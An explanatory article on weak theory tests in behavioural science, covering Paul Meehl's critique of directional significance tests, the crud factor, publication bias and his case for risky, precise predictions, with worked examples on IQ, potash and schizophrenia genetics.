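# Weak tests of theory in behavioural science and Paul Meehl's case for risky predictions

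## Theories, statistical hypotheses and significance tests

In psychology and neighbouring sciences, researchers usually test a theory by using it to predict that two groups of people will differ on some measure. They then collect data and use a significance test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would readily produce. Paul Meehl (1920–2003), a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, argued in 1967 that this procedure is far too lenient. A theory with no merit will often pass, and better experiments make passing easier. Meehl wanted researchers to test theories with risky predictions instead, which would probably fail if the theory were false.

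Ronald Fisher (1890–1962), a British statistician and geneticist, made significance tests a standard research tool from the 1920s, with farm trials among their early uses. Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, held that no amount of evidence can establish a scientific theory, so scientists should put their theories to tests that could refute them. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, complained that psychologists had not integrated Fisher's ideas with Popper's, and suspected that the two might be incompatible.

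The argument now also applies to research that compares language models' answers with people's and draws conclusions about the human mind. A language model is a computer program, usually a large neural network, trained on a vast quantity of text to predict the next word. It replies to a question or instruction piece by piece, and with a suitable prompt the reply can resemble that of a study participant.

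### Girls' and boys' test scores

Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, explained significance tests with the example of whether girls are, on average, more intelligent than boys. No intelligence test is perfectly reliable. A researcher also cannot test every child, so the researcher gives an IQ test to 100 girls and 100 boys. The girls average 5 points more.

Those 5 points may not reflect any difference between girls and boys in general. Part of the gap may be measurement error, since a child who slept badly or guessed well gets a misleading score. Part may be sampling error, the chance difference between a sample's average and the population's average. A different 100 girls would probably have had a slightly different average.

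The true difference, δ, is the average of all girls minus the average of all boys. The *point null* is the hypothesis that δ is exactly zero. A researcher running a significance test supposes that the point null is true and calculates how often a study of the same size would show a gap at least as large as the one observed.

Meehl left out the arithmetic. The standard deviation of IQ scores, which measures how far individual children lie from the average, is typically about 15 points. With 100 children in each group, the gap between the two sample averages has a standard error of √(15²/100 + 15²/100), or about 2.1 points. This is the typical size of the chance fluctuation from one study to the next. The observed gap of 5 points is 2.4 times as large. If δ were zero, just under 2% of such studies would show a gap of 5 points or more in either direction, so the p-value is just under 0.02.

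*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a result at least this extreme if *every* assumption behind the calculation is correct, including the null. Textbooks often leave out the condition that the other assumptions must also hold. If the girls in the sample came from better-off schools than the boys, for example, the p-value could be tiny even though δ was zero.

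A researcher who expects girls to score higher has little interest in a difference the other way. By 1967 many psychologists were therefore testing the *directional null*, the hypothesis that δ is zero or less, meaning that there is no difference or boys are ahead. Rejecting it leaves only the alternative that girls are ahead (δ > 0). Because the directional null covers many values of δ, it does not give a single probability for the data. Researchers therefore use δ = 0, the value in that range most favourable to a girls' lead, which here gives a probability of slightly under 1%. This is an upper bound. If boys were truly 2 points ahead, for example, a 5-point lead for girls would be rarer still, occurring in about 1 study in 2,000.

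The *significance level* is the cut-off that the researcher fixes in advance, usually 5% or 1%, and a result is "statistically significant" if its p-value is at or below it. The girls' lead is significant at both levels. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* that current practice mixes two approaches. Fisher treated the p-value as a measure of the evidence against the null in a single study. The fixed level comes from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, two statisticians who worked together in the 1930s and wanted a decision rule that would keep mistakes rare over a long run of studies.

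The rule can lead to two kinds of mistake. A Type I error is rejecting a null that is true, for example concluding that girls are ahead when they are not. The significance level caps how often this happens. A Type II error is failing to reject a null that is false, for example missing a lead that girls do have. *Power* is the probability of avoiding a Type II error when the true difference has a stated size. With 100 children in each group and a directional test at the 5% level, power is about 76% if girls are 5 points ahead, but only about 24% if they are 2 points ahead. A stricter significance level lowers power. At the 1% level, power to detect the 5-point lead is about 51%.

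Meehl listed three ways to raise power without loosening the significance level. The researcher can improve the logical structure of the study, perhaps by comparing sisters with brothers so that family background cancels out. The researcher can also control irrelevant influences more tightly, which reduces the spread of scores within each group, or test more children. Testing about 112 girls and 112 boys would give an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point lead, the sort of figure Meehl mentioned as a planning target for power.

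### From a difference to a theory

The question in the example was only about two averages, and the test addressed it directly. Meehl pointed out that in most research, the investigator wants to know about underlying causes or processes, such as unconscious processes, genes, learning or social pressure. A *substantive theory* is a claim about the causes or processes that produce behaviour. A *statistical hypothesis* is a claim about a number in a population, such as δ > 0. Researchers derive the statistical hypothesis from the theory, often rather loosely, and the significance test applies only to the hypothesis.

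Suppose a psychologist believes that parents talk more to baby daughters than to baby sons, and that early conversation raises intelligence. She would predict that girls score higher than boys on an intelligence test. A colleague who thinks girls simply mature faster, and so are ahead at any given school age, would predict the same thing. A sceptic might say that the test favours skills girls practise more. All three expect δ > 0, so a significant lead for girls would not help us decide among their explanations, however small the p-value.

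In practice, researchers blur the distinction between a theory and a statistical hypothesis. Meehl described investigators who obtain p < .001 and come away feeling that their theory has support of about .999 (1 − .001). He argued that they feel this confidence even though no competent psychologist would defend the subtraction if asked.

Inferring a probability of .999 from a p-value of .001 involves two mistakes, one of which the American psychologist and statistician Jacob Cohen explained. The p-value is the probability of the data given the null, whereas the researcher wants the probability of the null given the data. Cohen (1994), in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)*, showed how much these can differ, using the example of a screening test for schizophrenia. About 2% of adults have the condition. The test detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. Among 1,000 adults, roughly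 20 have schizophrenia and 19 of those test positive, while about 30 of the 980 healthy people also test positive. If the null is that a person is healthy, a positive result has a probability of only 3% under the null and is significant at the 5% level, yet some 60% of the people who test positive are healthy.

Cohen acknowledged that the result is this extreme because schizophrenia is rare, but the logic doesn't depend on rarity. Calculating the probability of the null from the p-value requires knowing how probable the null was beforehand, and in most research nobody knows that. Cohen also borrowed an example of the same faulty reasoning: an American is probably not a member of Congress; this person is a member of Congress; therefore this person is probably not an American.

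The other mistake would remain even if a researcher somehow knew that the directional null had a probability of just .001. The .999 would then belong to the claim that girls are ahead, and not to the theory about conversation with babies. Since the theory implies that girls are ahead, it cannot be more probable than that claim:

P(theory | data) ≤ P(δ > 0 | data)

So .999 is a ceiling on the theory's probability, and the true value could lie anywhere beneath it. Meehl was still making this point in *Causal and inferential relations between substantive theory, statistical hypothesis, and observational data* (2003), a handout for a talk two weeks before he died. It shows the theory, the statistical hypothesis and the observations in a row, with a separate problem in each gap. Inferring the statistical hypothesis from the observations was a problem for statisticians, while inferring the theory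 from that hypothesis was one for logicians and people who study how theories work.

Surveys suggest that these confusions are common. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how people read statistical results, with more than 15,000 participants, nearly all students, researchers or professionals. In an influential British survey from 1986, 70 academic psychologists judged six statements about a result with p = .01. All six were false, but three were each accepted by between 60% and 86% of the psychologists. In a later study using the same statements, 80% of those who taught research methods got at least one wrong.

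The review does not give a single error rate. Lytsy and colleagues found that some of the questionnaires were unclear or mistaken, and that the groups surveyed were too varied to compare directly. The 1986 survey is also more relevant to the mistake Cohen described than to the one Meehl described, because its "experimental hypothesis" was only that two population averages differ. A 2023 survey of 1,839 authors and editors of scientific journals addressed Meehl's concern more closely, finding that belief in a theory rose with the number of significant results. Some rise may be reasonable; Meehl objected to how much researchers let such results raise their belief.

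### Potash and corn

Meehl used the example of a farmer to explain why significance tests served Fisher's agricultural colleagues well, even though they provide so little evidence about theories. The farmer wants to know whether putting potash, a potassium fertiliser, on the soil will produce more corn. Some plots, chosen at random, get potash and the rest do not. At harvest the treated plots yield more, and a significance test rejects the null hypothesis of no difference.

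Here the statistical hypothesis is that the two kinds of plot differ in yield, and the substantive theory is that potash made the difference. Meehl thought only a logician would bother to distinguish these claims, because a difference in yield would have almost no other plausible explanation. Everyone knows that corn draws nutrients from the soil. The harvest cannot have influenced what the farmer did in spring, and random allocation makes it unlikely that the treated plots were better land to begin with.

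No experimenter assigned the children their sex, so everything else that differs between girls' and boys' lives remains a possible explanation. Even with random assignment, a difference between groups would not be enough to support a theory about why a treatment works. An agronomist who claimed that potash works by helping the plant hold water would need evidence beyond the difference in yield. The difference is nearly enough when the theory asserts little more than that the treatment works, but psychological theories usually assert a good deal more.

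### Failed and successful predictions

In logic, a failed prediction counts more heavily against a theory than a successful one counts for it. If the theory about conversation with babies is true, girls are ahead. If girls are not ahead, it follows that the theory must be false, an argument logicians call *modus tollens*. If girls are ahead, it does not follow that the theory is true, because the faster-maturing theory predicts the same lead and may be the right one. Concluding from the lead that the theory is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

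Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. Successful predictions never prove a theory, but a theory deserves some credit if it survives tests that put it at serious risk of refutation. Popper called this credit *corroboration*. Meehl leaned towards Popper but thought that people could accept the asymmetry without accepting Popper's whole philosophy.

Meehl thought psychologists routinely ignored the asymmetry between confirming and refuting a theory. He invented a theorist called Fisbee, whose theory has passed seven significance tests and failed three. The typical reviewer counts the results, declares the theory rather well supported and calls for research on the discrepancies. Meehl thought this preposterous, because the three failures should hurt the theory far more than the seven successes help it.

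That verdict needs a qualification. *Modus tollens* requires the premise that girls are not ahead, and a non-significant result does not establish it, because the study may have missed a real lead. If Fisbee's prediction were true and each study had a 70% chance of detecting the difference (a power of 70%), seven successes and three failures would be the record to expect. Power in psychology has often been lower than that. Cohen put the typical figure at about 50% for effects of medium size, so a correct prediction of such an effect would fail about half its tests. Meehl remarked that reviewers who try to make theoretical sense of such a record are mostly interpreting differences in power. A non-significant result therefore counts heavily against a theory only when the study had high power to detect the difference the theory implies. Even then, the fault may lie in an auxiliary assumption,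 such as that the IQ test measures intelligence equally well in girls and boys.

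## Meehl's argument that better experiments make weaker tests

Meehl argued in 1967 that more precise measurement usually gives theories a harder test in physics but an easier one in psychology. He called this a paradox and admitted that he could not resolve it to his satisfaction.

Meehl assumed that the point null is almost always false and that psychological theories usually predict only the direction of a difference. If both assumptions are right, a theory with no truth in it has about an even chance of passing a sufficiently powerful test.

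### Why two groups are almost never exactly equal

One of Meehl's examples paired two seemingly unrelated things: how fast schoolchildren name colours and their fathers' religion. Religious preference is correlated with social class, which is correlated with vocabulary and eagerness to please a teacher. A child from a denomination with elaborate services might also take more notice of bright colours. Two religious groups would have exactly the same average speed only if every influence on colour naming were equal in both, or if the differences cancelled out exactly. Meehl thought no psychologist or statistician would give this more than a negligible probability, and survey data on Minnesota high-school seniors seemed to support that judgement.

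Random assignment weakens the argument, since it tends to even out participants' backgrounds. Meehl believed the argument still held, because nearly anything an experimenter does to people will slightly alter their alertness, mood or wish to please. He was confident, for example, that people who had gone ten hours without food would differ in how well they named colours from people who had just eaten a full meal, if the study was large enough and measured the skill reliably. The difference would arise because hungry people are more aroused, and no interesting theory connects hunger with colour names.

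Readers who doubt this can limit the argument to groups that exist before the study, such as girls and boys. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, mostly limited it to such groups, although some of his colleagues and students thought he was conceding too much. He still applied it to experiments whose interpretation depends on a trait participants already have, as when a theory implies that stress will affect introverts and extraverts differently.

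### The two urns

Meehl imagined two urns to work out how often a worthless theory would succeed. One holds a counter for every possible theory in some field, such as mammalian learning. The other holds a counter for every possible experiment in that field. Each experiment compares two groups, one of which is labelled "experimental" at random. Since the point null is almost always false, the two groups nearly always differ, and the experimental group scores higher in half of the experiments.

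Now someone draws a theory and an experiment at random and pretends that the theory predicts a lead for the experimental group. The theory has no bearing on the experiment, yet the prediction is correct half the time. To pass the test, the result must also be significant:

P(worthless theory passes) = ½ × P(significant | direction right) + ½ × P(significant | direction wrong)

The first of the two conditional probabilities is the power of the study. The second is tiny in all but the smallest studies, because chance would have to produce a significant result in the opposite direction to the real difference. As power approaches 1, the theory's chance of passing approaches ½. The chance is 5% when there is no difference at all, but most researchers assume that figure applies to false theories in general.

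Meehl expected some readers to accuse him of using the principle of insufficient reason, which gives alternatives equal probabilities merely because nobody knows a reason to favour one. He replied that the probability of one half came from the random labelling of the groups, just as the probability of heads comes from how people toss a coin. Others objected that nobody could list all possible theories and experiments. In 1990 Meehl answered that significance tests depend on an equally vague collection, all the studies that researchers will ever run. A simpler answer is that the argument doesn't need the urns, because in any single experiment with a real difference, a direction chosen by coin toss has an even chance of being right.

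Actual researchers choose directions more sensibly than this. Meehl joked that even his grandmother's psychological theories had some truth in them, and he later described how common sense helps researchers with a bad theory predict the right direction. Desirable traits tend to go together, so a researcher who predicts that two mental abilities will correlate positively will nearly always be right, whatever theory the prediction came from. Meehl therefore treated ½ as a lower bound on the chance of success when power is perfect. In real studies, limited power lowers that chance, and Meehl said that nobody could tell in general whether this effect or that of common sense was larger.

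In *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research* (1968), Meehl's Minnesota colleague David Lykken assumed that "unrelated" psychological variables have a typical correlation of about .20, positive or negative. He roughly estimated that a worthless theory would then have about a 1 in 4 chance of a significant result in its favour in a study of 100 people. Meehl later put the chance at about 1 in 3, under somewhat different assumptions.

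Lykken also examined a published study whose prediction had succeeded. A researcher had proposed that some psychiatric patients unconsciously believe that women conceive through the mouth and give birth through the anus. Such patients should be prone to eating disorders, and should see frogs in inkblots, because a frog has a single opening for eggs and waste. Of 31 patients who saw frogs, 19 had eating disorders, compared with 5 of 31 who did not see frogs, a highly significant difference. Lykken asked 20 colleagues, most of them clinicians, to estimate the theory's probability before and after he told them the result. The median answer was 1% each time. They found it easier to believe, for instance, that squeamish people tend both to see frogs and to have trouble eating. The sample was small, and colleagues of a sceptic may have been sympathetic to his view, but their reaction was reasonable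 because the result favoured every explanation that implied a positive correlation.

### What precision does in physics

A physical theory usually predicts a particular value. Physicists measure the quantity and check whether the result differs from the prediction by more than measurement error could explain. The predicted value is the null hypothesis, so a significant difference counts against the theory. As measurement error shrinks, fewer results are consistent with the theory. With perfect measurement, any discrepancy would refute it, and a theory with no truth in it would have almost no chance of passing the test.

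Meehl acknowledged exceptions, including physical theories that predict the shape of a curve and leave some of its numbers to be estimated from the data. Lykken pointed out that natural scientists have another advantage, because they can often control their experiments so well that unexplained background differences almost vanish.

Suppose that girls are ahead of boys by 0.1 standard deviations, or 1.5 IQ points. A worthless theory predicts a direction chosen at random, which is tested with a one-sided test at the 5% level. A second theory wrongly predicts that girls are ahead by exactly 0.3 standard deviations, and that value is tested with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The table shows how these two theories, and a correct theory of each kind, would do.

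| Children in each group | Worthless theory guesses a direction and passes | Correct directional theory passes | Wrong theory predicts exactly 0.3 and survives | Correct theory predicts exactly 0.1 and survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | .07 | .13 | .83 | .95 |
| 500 | .24 | .47 | .11 | .95 |
| 5,000 | .50 | over .99 | nearly 0 | .95 |

With 50 children in each group, a directional prediction passes only if the observed gap is at least 0.33 standard deviations in the right direction. With 5,000, a gap of 0.03 is enough. The point prediction of 0.3 becomes harder to pass as the groups grow. With 50 children in each, it passes if the observed gap is anywhere between −0.09 and 0.69, so even a lead for boys may not refute it. With 5,000, the gap must be between 0.26 and 0.34.

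Meehl concluded that a success in psychology gives a theory *less* support as experiments improve. That is true if support depends on the risk that the theory's prediction would fail, as Popper thought. The worthless theory has a 93% chance of failing in the smallest study and a 50% chance in the largest. Another measure of support is the ratio of a correct theory's chance of passing to a worthless theory's. In the table, this ratio is about 2 to 1 for directional predictions at every sample size, so their success gives about the same support however large the study is. For point predictions, the ratio is a negligible 1.1 to 1 in the smallest study, about 8 to 1 with 500 children in each group, and enormous with 5,000.

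Larger samples make a failed directional prediction more damaging to a theory, because a correct theory's predictions rarely fail in the largest studies. Herbert Keuth and others disputed Meehl's argument in the 1970s, and whether it holds depends partly on how one weighs failed predictions against successful ones.

### Seven for and three against

Reviewers usually judge a theory by more than one test. The reviewer of Fisbee's theory counted seven successes and three failures. The urn argument gives another reason not to count results this way, because each success may have had a 50% chance of occurring even if the theory had no merit.

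Suppose that Fisbee's ten studies tested separate predictions, and that every true difference was 0.1 standard deviations. With 5,000 people per group, a correct theory would almost certainly pass all ten tests and would practically never pass exactly seven, whereas a worthless theory would pass exactly seven about 12% of the time. Seven passes out of ten would therefore be very strong evidence against Fisbee's theory. With 500 people per group, a correct theory would pass exactly seven about 9% of the time and a worthless one about 0.2% of the time, so the same record would favour the theory by roughly 40 to 1.

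A reviewer who looks only at the tally cannot tell these cases apart. Tables in review articles typically mark significant results with asterisks, one for the 5% level, two for 1% and three for 0.1%. But a result may get three asterisks just because the study was large.

The calculation also shows that a set of directional results can be informative if the reviewer knows the power of the studies and has all of them. Lykken was hopeful about this approach because a worthless theory has only a (½)ⁿ chance of getting *n* independent directional predictions right, or about one in a thousand for ten predictions. He warned that tests of one theory are seldom fully independent, since they often share assumptions and sometimes participants. Meehl was more pessimistic because he thought researchers explained away many failures and left others unpublished.

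### Explaining failures away

One of Meehl's examples concerns a theory about how anxiety affects introverts' and extraverts' wish for company. To make students anxious, the researcher falsely tells them that they failed a mid-term exam. The students then make up stories about pictures, and the researcher scores the stories for signs that they want company. If the prediction fails, the researcher can say that the good students did not believe the grade, or that the stories don't reveal what people want. Either excuse may be correct. To get a prediction from the theory, the researcher had to assume that the students would believe the grade and that the stories would reveal what they want, and both assumptions were doubtful from the start.

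In 1967 Meehl complained that psychologists freely used *ad hoc* explanations, devised after the event to protect a theory. He blamed this partly on the profession's admiration for clever experiments, such as a new way to induce an emotion or a subtle way to detect one. Cleverer methods tend to require more doubtful assumptions, which give researchers more excuses if the prediction fails.

The next experiment may then test the excuse. It will also depend on doubtful assumptions, which the researcher can blame if it fails. Meehl thought that a diligent researcher could continue like this for years "without ever once refuting or corroborating so much as a single strand" of the theory, while publishing a long list of papers and becoming a full professor. He conceded that his remarks about the profession were impressionistic.

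### Ten factors that obscure the record

In his 1990 paper Meehl described reading a careful and fair review of the research on an old friend's theory. Afterwards he could not tell whether the evidence refuted the theory, supported it or did neither. He blamed ten factors that he thought were usually large, varied from study to study, and worked in opposite directions. His complaint covered explanatory theories in fields such as clinical, personality and social psychology. He exempted purely practical questions, such as whether a certain sign on an inkblot test predicts suicide.

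The first five factors make good theories look bad, because a prediction may fail even though the theory is true:

1. Loose derivation. The reasoning from the theory to the prediction includes unstated steps, any of which may be wrong.
2. Doubtful auxiliary assumptions. The false exam grade may not make students anxious, or the stories may not reveal a wish for company.
3. Other things that are not equal. The grade may make some students angry as well as anxious, and the anger may hide the effect of the anxiety.
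4. Experimenter error. An assistant may give the bad news in the wrong way or cut the stories short.
5. Low power. The study may have too few participants to detect a real difference.

The next four make poor theories look good:

6. The crud factor. This is Meehl's name for the real but theoretically uninformative correlations among almost all social and psychological variables. They allow worthless theories to pass directional tests.
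7. Pilot studies. Researchers often try a prediction out on a small scale. If they see no trend, they drop it, and the unfavourable evidence never reaches a journal. If they see one, they choose a sample large enough to make it significant.
8. Selective submission. Researchers are likelier to send a journal their significant results. Meehl found several unsubmitted studies in his own files when his department moved to a new building.
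9. Selective acceptance. Editors and referees also prefer significant results.

The last can work either way:

10. Overrated measures. Researchers cite evidence that a test has some validity and from then on treat it as simply "valid". If an introversion questionnaire has a correlation of only .40 with introversion, the two share just 16% of their variation. Whatever else the questionnaire measures could produce a false success or conceal a true one.

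Some of these factors are harder to classify than Meehl implies. He put experimenter error among the factors that harm good theories, but his example was an assistant whose enthusiasm for the theory unintentionally influences the results. Such an assistant might well help a bad theory. Lykken had counted the same kind of bias among the sources of misleading correlations.

Meehl then calculated how these factors might affect the published record of a true theory. He supposed that the theory implied a correlation of .50, which a typical study had a 96% chance of detecting. He gave each of two auxiliary assumptions a probability of .85, and put the chance that other things were equal at .80 and the chance that the experimenter had done everything properly at .90. He concluded that about 59 of 100 studies would succeed. If journals published all the successes but only about a quarter of the failures,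 84% of the published studies would support the theory.

For a completely false theory, he assumed that background correlations averaged about .30, and that pilot studies led researchers to pairs of variables with correlations nearer .40. The false theory would then succeed in 43 of 100 studies, and selective publication would raise its success rate in the journals to 74%. A reader would have to tell a true theory from a false one by the difference between published success rates of 84% and 74%.

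Meehl understated his case, because his figure of 59 includes only one of the two auxiliary assumptions. With both, the true theory succeeds in about 50 studies out of 100, and its published success rate drops to 79%. The other numbers were Meehl's own guesses, which he called somewhat pessimistic, and he had found no hard data on how editors chose papers. The example therefore shows only that true and false theories *could* have almost the same record.

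Pilot studies also matter to the 1967 argument because they can raise a worthless theory's success rate well above one half. Suppose every researcher ran a pilot study first, gave up if the trend went the wrong way, and otherwise ran an enormous study. Nearly every full-scale test would succeed, even if none of the theories had any truth to them. Meehl called this the "nightmare case". Limited money and time prevent it from fully occurring, but he said nobody knew how close psychology was to it.

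### Theories that fade away

If a theory's successes are easy to get and its failures are easy to excuse, evidence will rarely decide whether researchers keep it. Meehl wrote in 1978 that theories in clinical, personality and social psychology resemble the old soldiers in General Douglas MacArthur's farewell speech, who never die but fade away. Researchers take up a new theory with enthusiasm and apply it to one subject after another. Contradictory results accumulate, along with excuses for them, until researchers lose interest and move on.

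When Meehl was a student, around 1940, the journals were full of articles on "level of aspiration", meaning what people expect or demand of themselves. Psychologists hoped it would explain everything from mental illness to politics. By the 1970s some general textbooks did not mention it, and others gave it only a couple of sentences, though nobody had shown it to be wrong. Meehl put only part of the blame on significance tests. In the same article he listed 20 features of human psychology that make it hard to study scientifically, including the ethical limits on experiments.

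His more recent example was the "risky shift". In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. He used problems in which people advise an imaginary character, such as an engineer with a secure job who could move to a new company that might fail. Participants state the lowest chance of the company's success at which they would recommend the move, then discuss the problem and agree on a group answer. To general surprise, the groups usually accepted a lower chance of success than their members had accepted on average. Many researchers then tried to explain why groups take more risks.

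Meehl quoted a 1973 review in which the psychologist Dorwin Cartwright examined 196 papers on the subject from the 1960s. Cartwright concluded that the research cast serious doubt on the idea that groups take more risks than individuals. After ten years, nobody knew whether real-life groups took more or fewer risks than individuals, or how large any difference was.

The risky shift fits Meehl's description only in part. Researchers had found that some problems reliably made groups more *cautious*, and from 1969 psychologists began to replace the risky shift with a broader idea, group polarisation. It holds that discussion strengthens whichever tendency the members already share, so it leads to more risk on some problems and less on others. Many later experiments supported this idea. Contrary evidence did therefore lead psychologists to a better generalisation, although it took most of a decade.

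The older idea also still appears in recent research. Daneshi and Brass (2025), in *Does the risk-taking behaviour of a group influence individual risk-taking behaviour?*, asked 99 people to inflate virtual balloons in the company of five computer-generated figures. Participants generally took more risks as more of the figures joined in, and the effect was stronger when the figures behaved riskily. Daneshi and Brass described this as consistent with the risky shift, but people would also be expected to behave this way if they simply tend to copy those around them.

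## Meehl's case for risky predictions

In his 1978 article, Meehl explained risky predictions with a series of weather forecasts, all supposedly derived from his theory of climate.

### Rain in April

Meehl's weakest example is a forecast that it will rain at some time next April. Nobody is impressed when it comes true, because in most places it rains every April. His next example is a forecast of more rain in April than in May. This is no more impressive, even if the difference is highly statistically significant, because anyone could pick the wetter month half the time by tossing a coin.

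Next he forecasts rain on 7 of April's 30 days, and it rains on exactly 7. Listeners may take some notice, but they will probably think he was lucky. If 7 wet days are normal for the area and each day's weather is independent of the day before, someone who forecast 7 every year would be exactly right about one year in six.

Luck becomes a poor explanation if he correctly names the 7 days. There are about two million ways to choose 7 days out of 30, so a random choice would almost never succeed, although an experienced guesser would do somewhat better because wet days tend to come together. If he also forecasts the amount of rain for each day, such as 1.7 inches on 4 April and 2.3 inches on 9 April, and gets all seven about right, listeners would think that the theory "must have a lot going for it".

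At each step, someone without the theory would be less likely to forecast correctly. Greater precision usually has this effect, but not always. In a desert where it hardly ever rains, a forecast of exactly zero inches for every day in April is very precise but almost perfectly safe, while "some rain in April" is risky. A precise match also involves no risk if the forecaster could have adjusted the theory to fit any amount of rain.

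Even if the last forecast succeeded, Meehl would not conclude that his theory was literally true, since he thought that probably no theory is. He would take the success as a sign of *verisimilitude*, or nearness to the truth. A theory's verisimilitude depends only on how the world is, whereas its corroboration depends on the tests it has survived, so an untested theory may be very near the truth. In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, a second article from 1990, Meehl compared theories to newspaper reports of a car accident. A report that gets one driver's middle name wrong is not simply false, and one that gets the driver's whole name and the street wrong is worse but may still be partly true.

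### How much a success should raise belief

Meehl noted that Popper's followers and Bayesians would both prefer the riskier forecasts. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief and use Bayes' theorem to revise it when evidence arrives. They part from Popper over the theory itself. Popper valued bold theories, which are improbable at the outset because they rule out so much. A Bayesian would rather start with a probable theory and wants the *observation* to be improbable. The relevant quantity is the overall probability of the observation, allowing for the possibility that the theory is true and the possibility that it is false:

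P(theory | success) = P(theory) × P(success | theory) / P(success)

Suppose a researcher gives a theory a probability of .10, and the prediction is certain to succeed if the theory is true. If the prediction is directional and has a 1 in 2 chance of succeeding when the theory is false, its overall probability of success is .10 + (.90 × .50), or .55. A success then raises the theory's probability to .10/.55, or about .18. If the prediction has only a 1 in 50 chance of succeeding when the theory is false, its overall probability of success is .118, and a success raises the theory's probability to about .85.

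Both figures are upper limits, because few theories guarantee that their predictions will succeed. It takes several easy successes to match one hard one. Five directional successes in a row, from fully independent studies, would raise belief from .10 to .78, and a sixth would raise it past .85.

The figure of 1 in 50 is hard to estimate because it depends on what would happen if the theory were false, and so on every rival theory, including those nobody has thought of. If a rival also started with a probability of .10 and made the same prediction, a success would raise the probability of each to no more than .46. A successful precise prediction is therefore strong evidence for a particular theory only if no plausible rival implies the same result.

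### Auxiliary assumptions

The calculation assumes that the prediction follows from the theory alone. In the study of introverts and extraverts, the prediction also depended on whether the students believed the false exam grade and whether their stories revealed a wish for company. Meehl's 2003 handout joins the theory and all such assumptions in one formula, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is false.

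Physicists have the same problem, but Meehl thought it was less severe for them. They can more easily test their auxiliary assumptions separately, and those assumptions tend to come from the same body of knowledge as the theory under test. A physicist who uses a cyclotron to study nuclear particles relies on a theory of how the machine works, and that theory is largely about the behaviour of such particles. But a theory about introverts' wish for company gives no reason to believe that stories about pictures reveal that wish, so the psychologist has to establish this independently.

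### "Heads I win, tails you lose"

Meehl ran into this problem in his own research on schizophrenia. He conjectured that a single dominant gene causes an abnormality of the nervous system, that carriers develop an unusual personality as a result, and that about a quarter of them become schizophrenic. If so, half of patients' parents and half of their siblings should carry the gene. No test could identify carriers with certainty, but Meehl hoped to estimate how often some psychological sign appeared in carriers and in non-carriers.

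Suppose, using invented figures, that the sign appears in 80% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers. The predicted rate among patients' parents is then (½ × 80%) + (½ × 10%), or 45%. This is a point prediction, so it is risky. But if the true rate turned out to be 25%, Meehl would not necessarily abandon the gene hypothesis. He might conclude that his estimates for the sign were wrong, or that the original patients did not all have schizophrenia.

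Meehl proposed to count a successful prediction in a theory's favour while reserving the right not to count a failed one as a refutation. Popper had accused astrologers, Marxists and psychoanalysts of doing much the same, and Meehl asked whether he too was playing "heads I win, tails you lose". He decided that he was not being unreasonable, because the success of a precise prediction would be hard to explain if the theory were far from the truth.

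Suppose the theory is wrong and only 30% of the parents are carriers. If the assumptions about the sign are correct, it should appear in 31% of parents. It could still appear in 45%, but only if another error made up the difference, for example if the sign appeared in 30% of non-carriers instead of 10%. Nothing connects a mistake about genetics with a mistake about a psychological sign, so it would be a strange coincidence if the two cancelled out.

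Such a coincidence is harder to sustain across several predictions. A quarter of aunts, uncles and other second-degree relatives should carry the gene, so the sign should appear in 27.5% of them. If only 15% actually carried it, the sign would appear in 37.5%, given the false-positive rate that made the prediction for parents come out right.

The argument makes it implausible that errors cancelled out, but it doesn't rule out a different theory that also implies 45% and 27.5%. A theory that makes a bold prediction can also be wrong. Geneticists have since found that many genes contribute to schizophrenia, most of them only slightly.

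Bayes' theorem also helps answer Meehl's question about fairness. Suppose the theory has a probability of .10 and the auxiliary assumptions have a joint probability of .60, independent of the theory. If the theory and all the assumptions are true, the prediction is certain to succeed. If any of them is false, a precise prediction has a 1 in 50 chance of succeeding and a directional one has a 1 in 2 chance.

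| | Probability of the theory | Probability of the auxiliary assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the study | .10 | .60 |
| Precise prediction succeeds | .77 | .90 |
| Directional prediction succeeds | .15 | .62 |
| Either kind of prediction fails | .04 | .57 |

The precise success supports both the theory and the auxiliary assumptions, as Meehl thought it should. A failure doesn't refute the theory, but it reduces its probability by more than half. A success raises the theory's probability much more than a failure lowers it because a success was unlikely to begin with, at about 8%. This difference is fair, but it would be unfair to raise the probability to .77 after a success and leave it at .10 after a failure. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, sees no paradox, since a test can fail to detect an effect that exists.

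In *No Support Beyond Reach*, Chis-Ciure (2026) describes a "ratchet" in consciousness research, in which supporters credit successes to the whole theory and blame failures on details of measurement. Chis-Ciure proposes the rule that a success supports a part of the theory only if the corresponding failure would have counted against that part. The rule follows from probability theory when the researcher fixes the hypotheses and possible results in advance. If a success is more probable under a theory than under its rival, a failure must be less probable under the theory than under the rival, and so must count against the theory.

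Chis-Ciure applied the rule to a study in which supporters of two leading theories, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, had agreed on predictions beforehand. One prediction tested each theory's account of where consciousness arises in the brain. It did not test the mathematical or computational ideas at the centre of either theory, so a failure would not have counted against those ideas. Yet under the plan, supporters could still have claimed a success for the theory as a whole. Chis-Ciure proposes that researchers record, before seeing any data, which parts of a theory each possible result would count against.

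Meehl's gene theory meets this standard, because he named the gene among the things a failure would call into question. But he never said how many failures would make him give up the gene. He thought doubtful auxiliary assumptions made it hard for any social scientist to say this in advance.

### Between a direction and a number

Few psychological theories are strong enough to predict an exact figure such as 45%. Meehl suspected that significance tests had given psychologists an illusion of rigour and discouraged them from looking for anything better than "the Xs differ from the Ys". He suggested several kinds of prediction that are riskier than predicting only the direction of a difference but less demanding than predicting an exact value.

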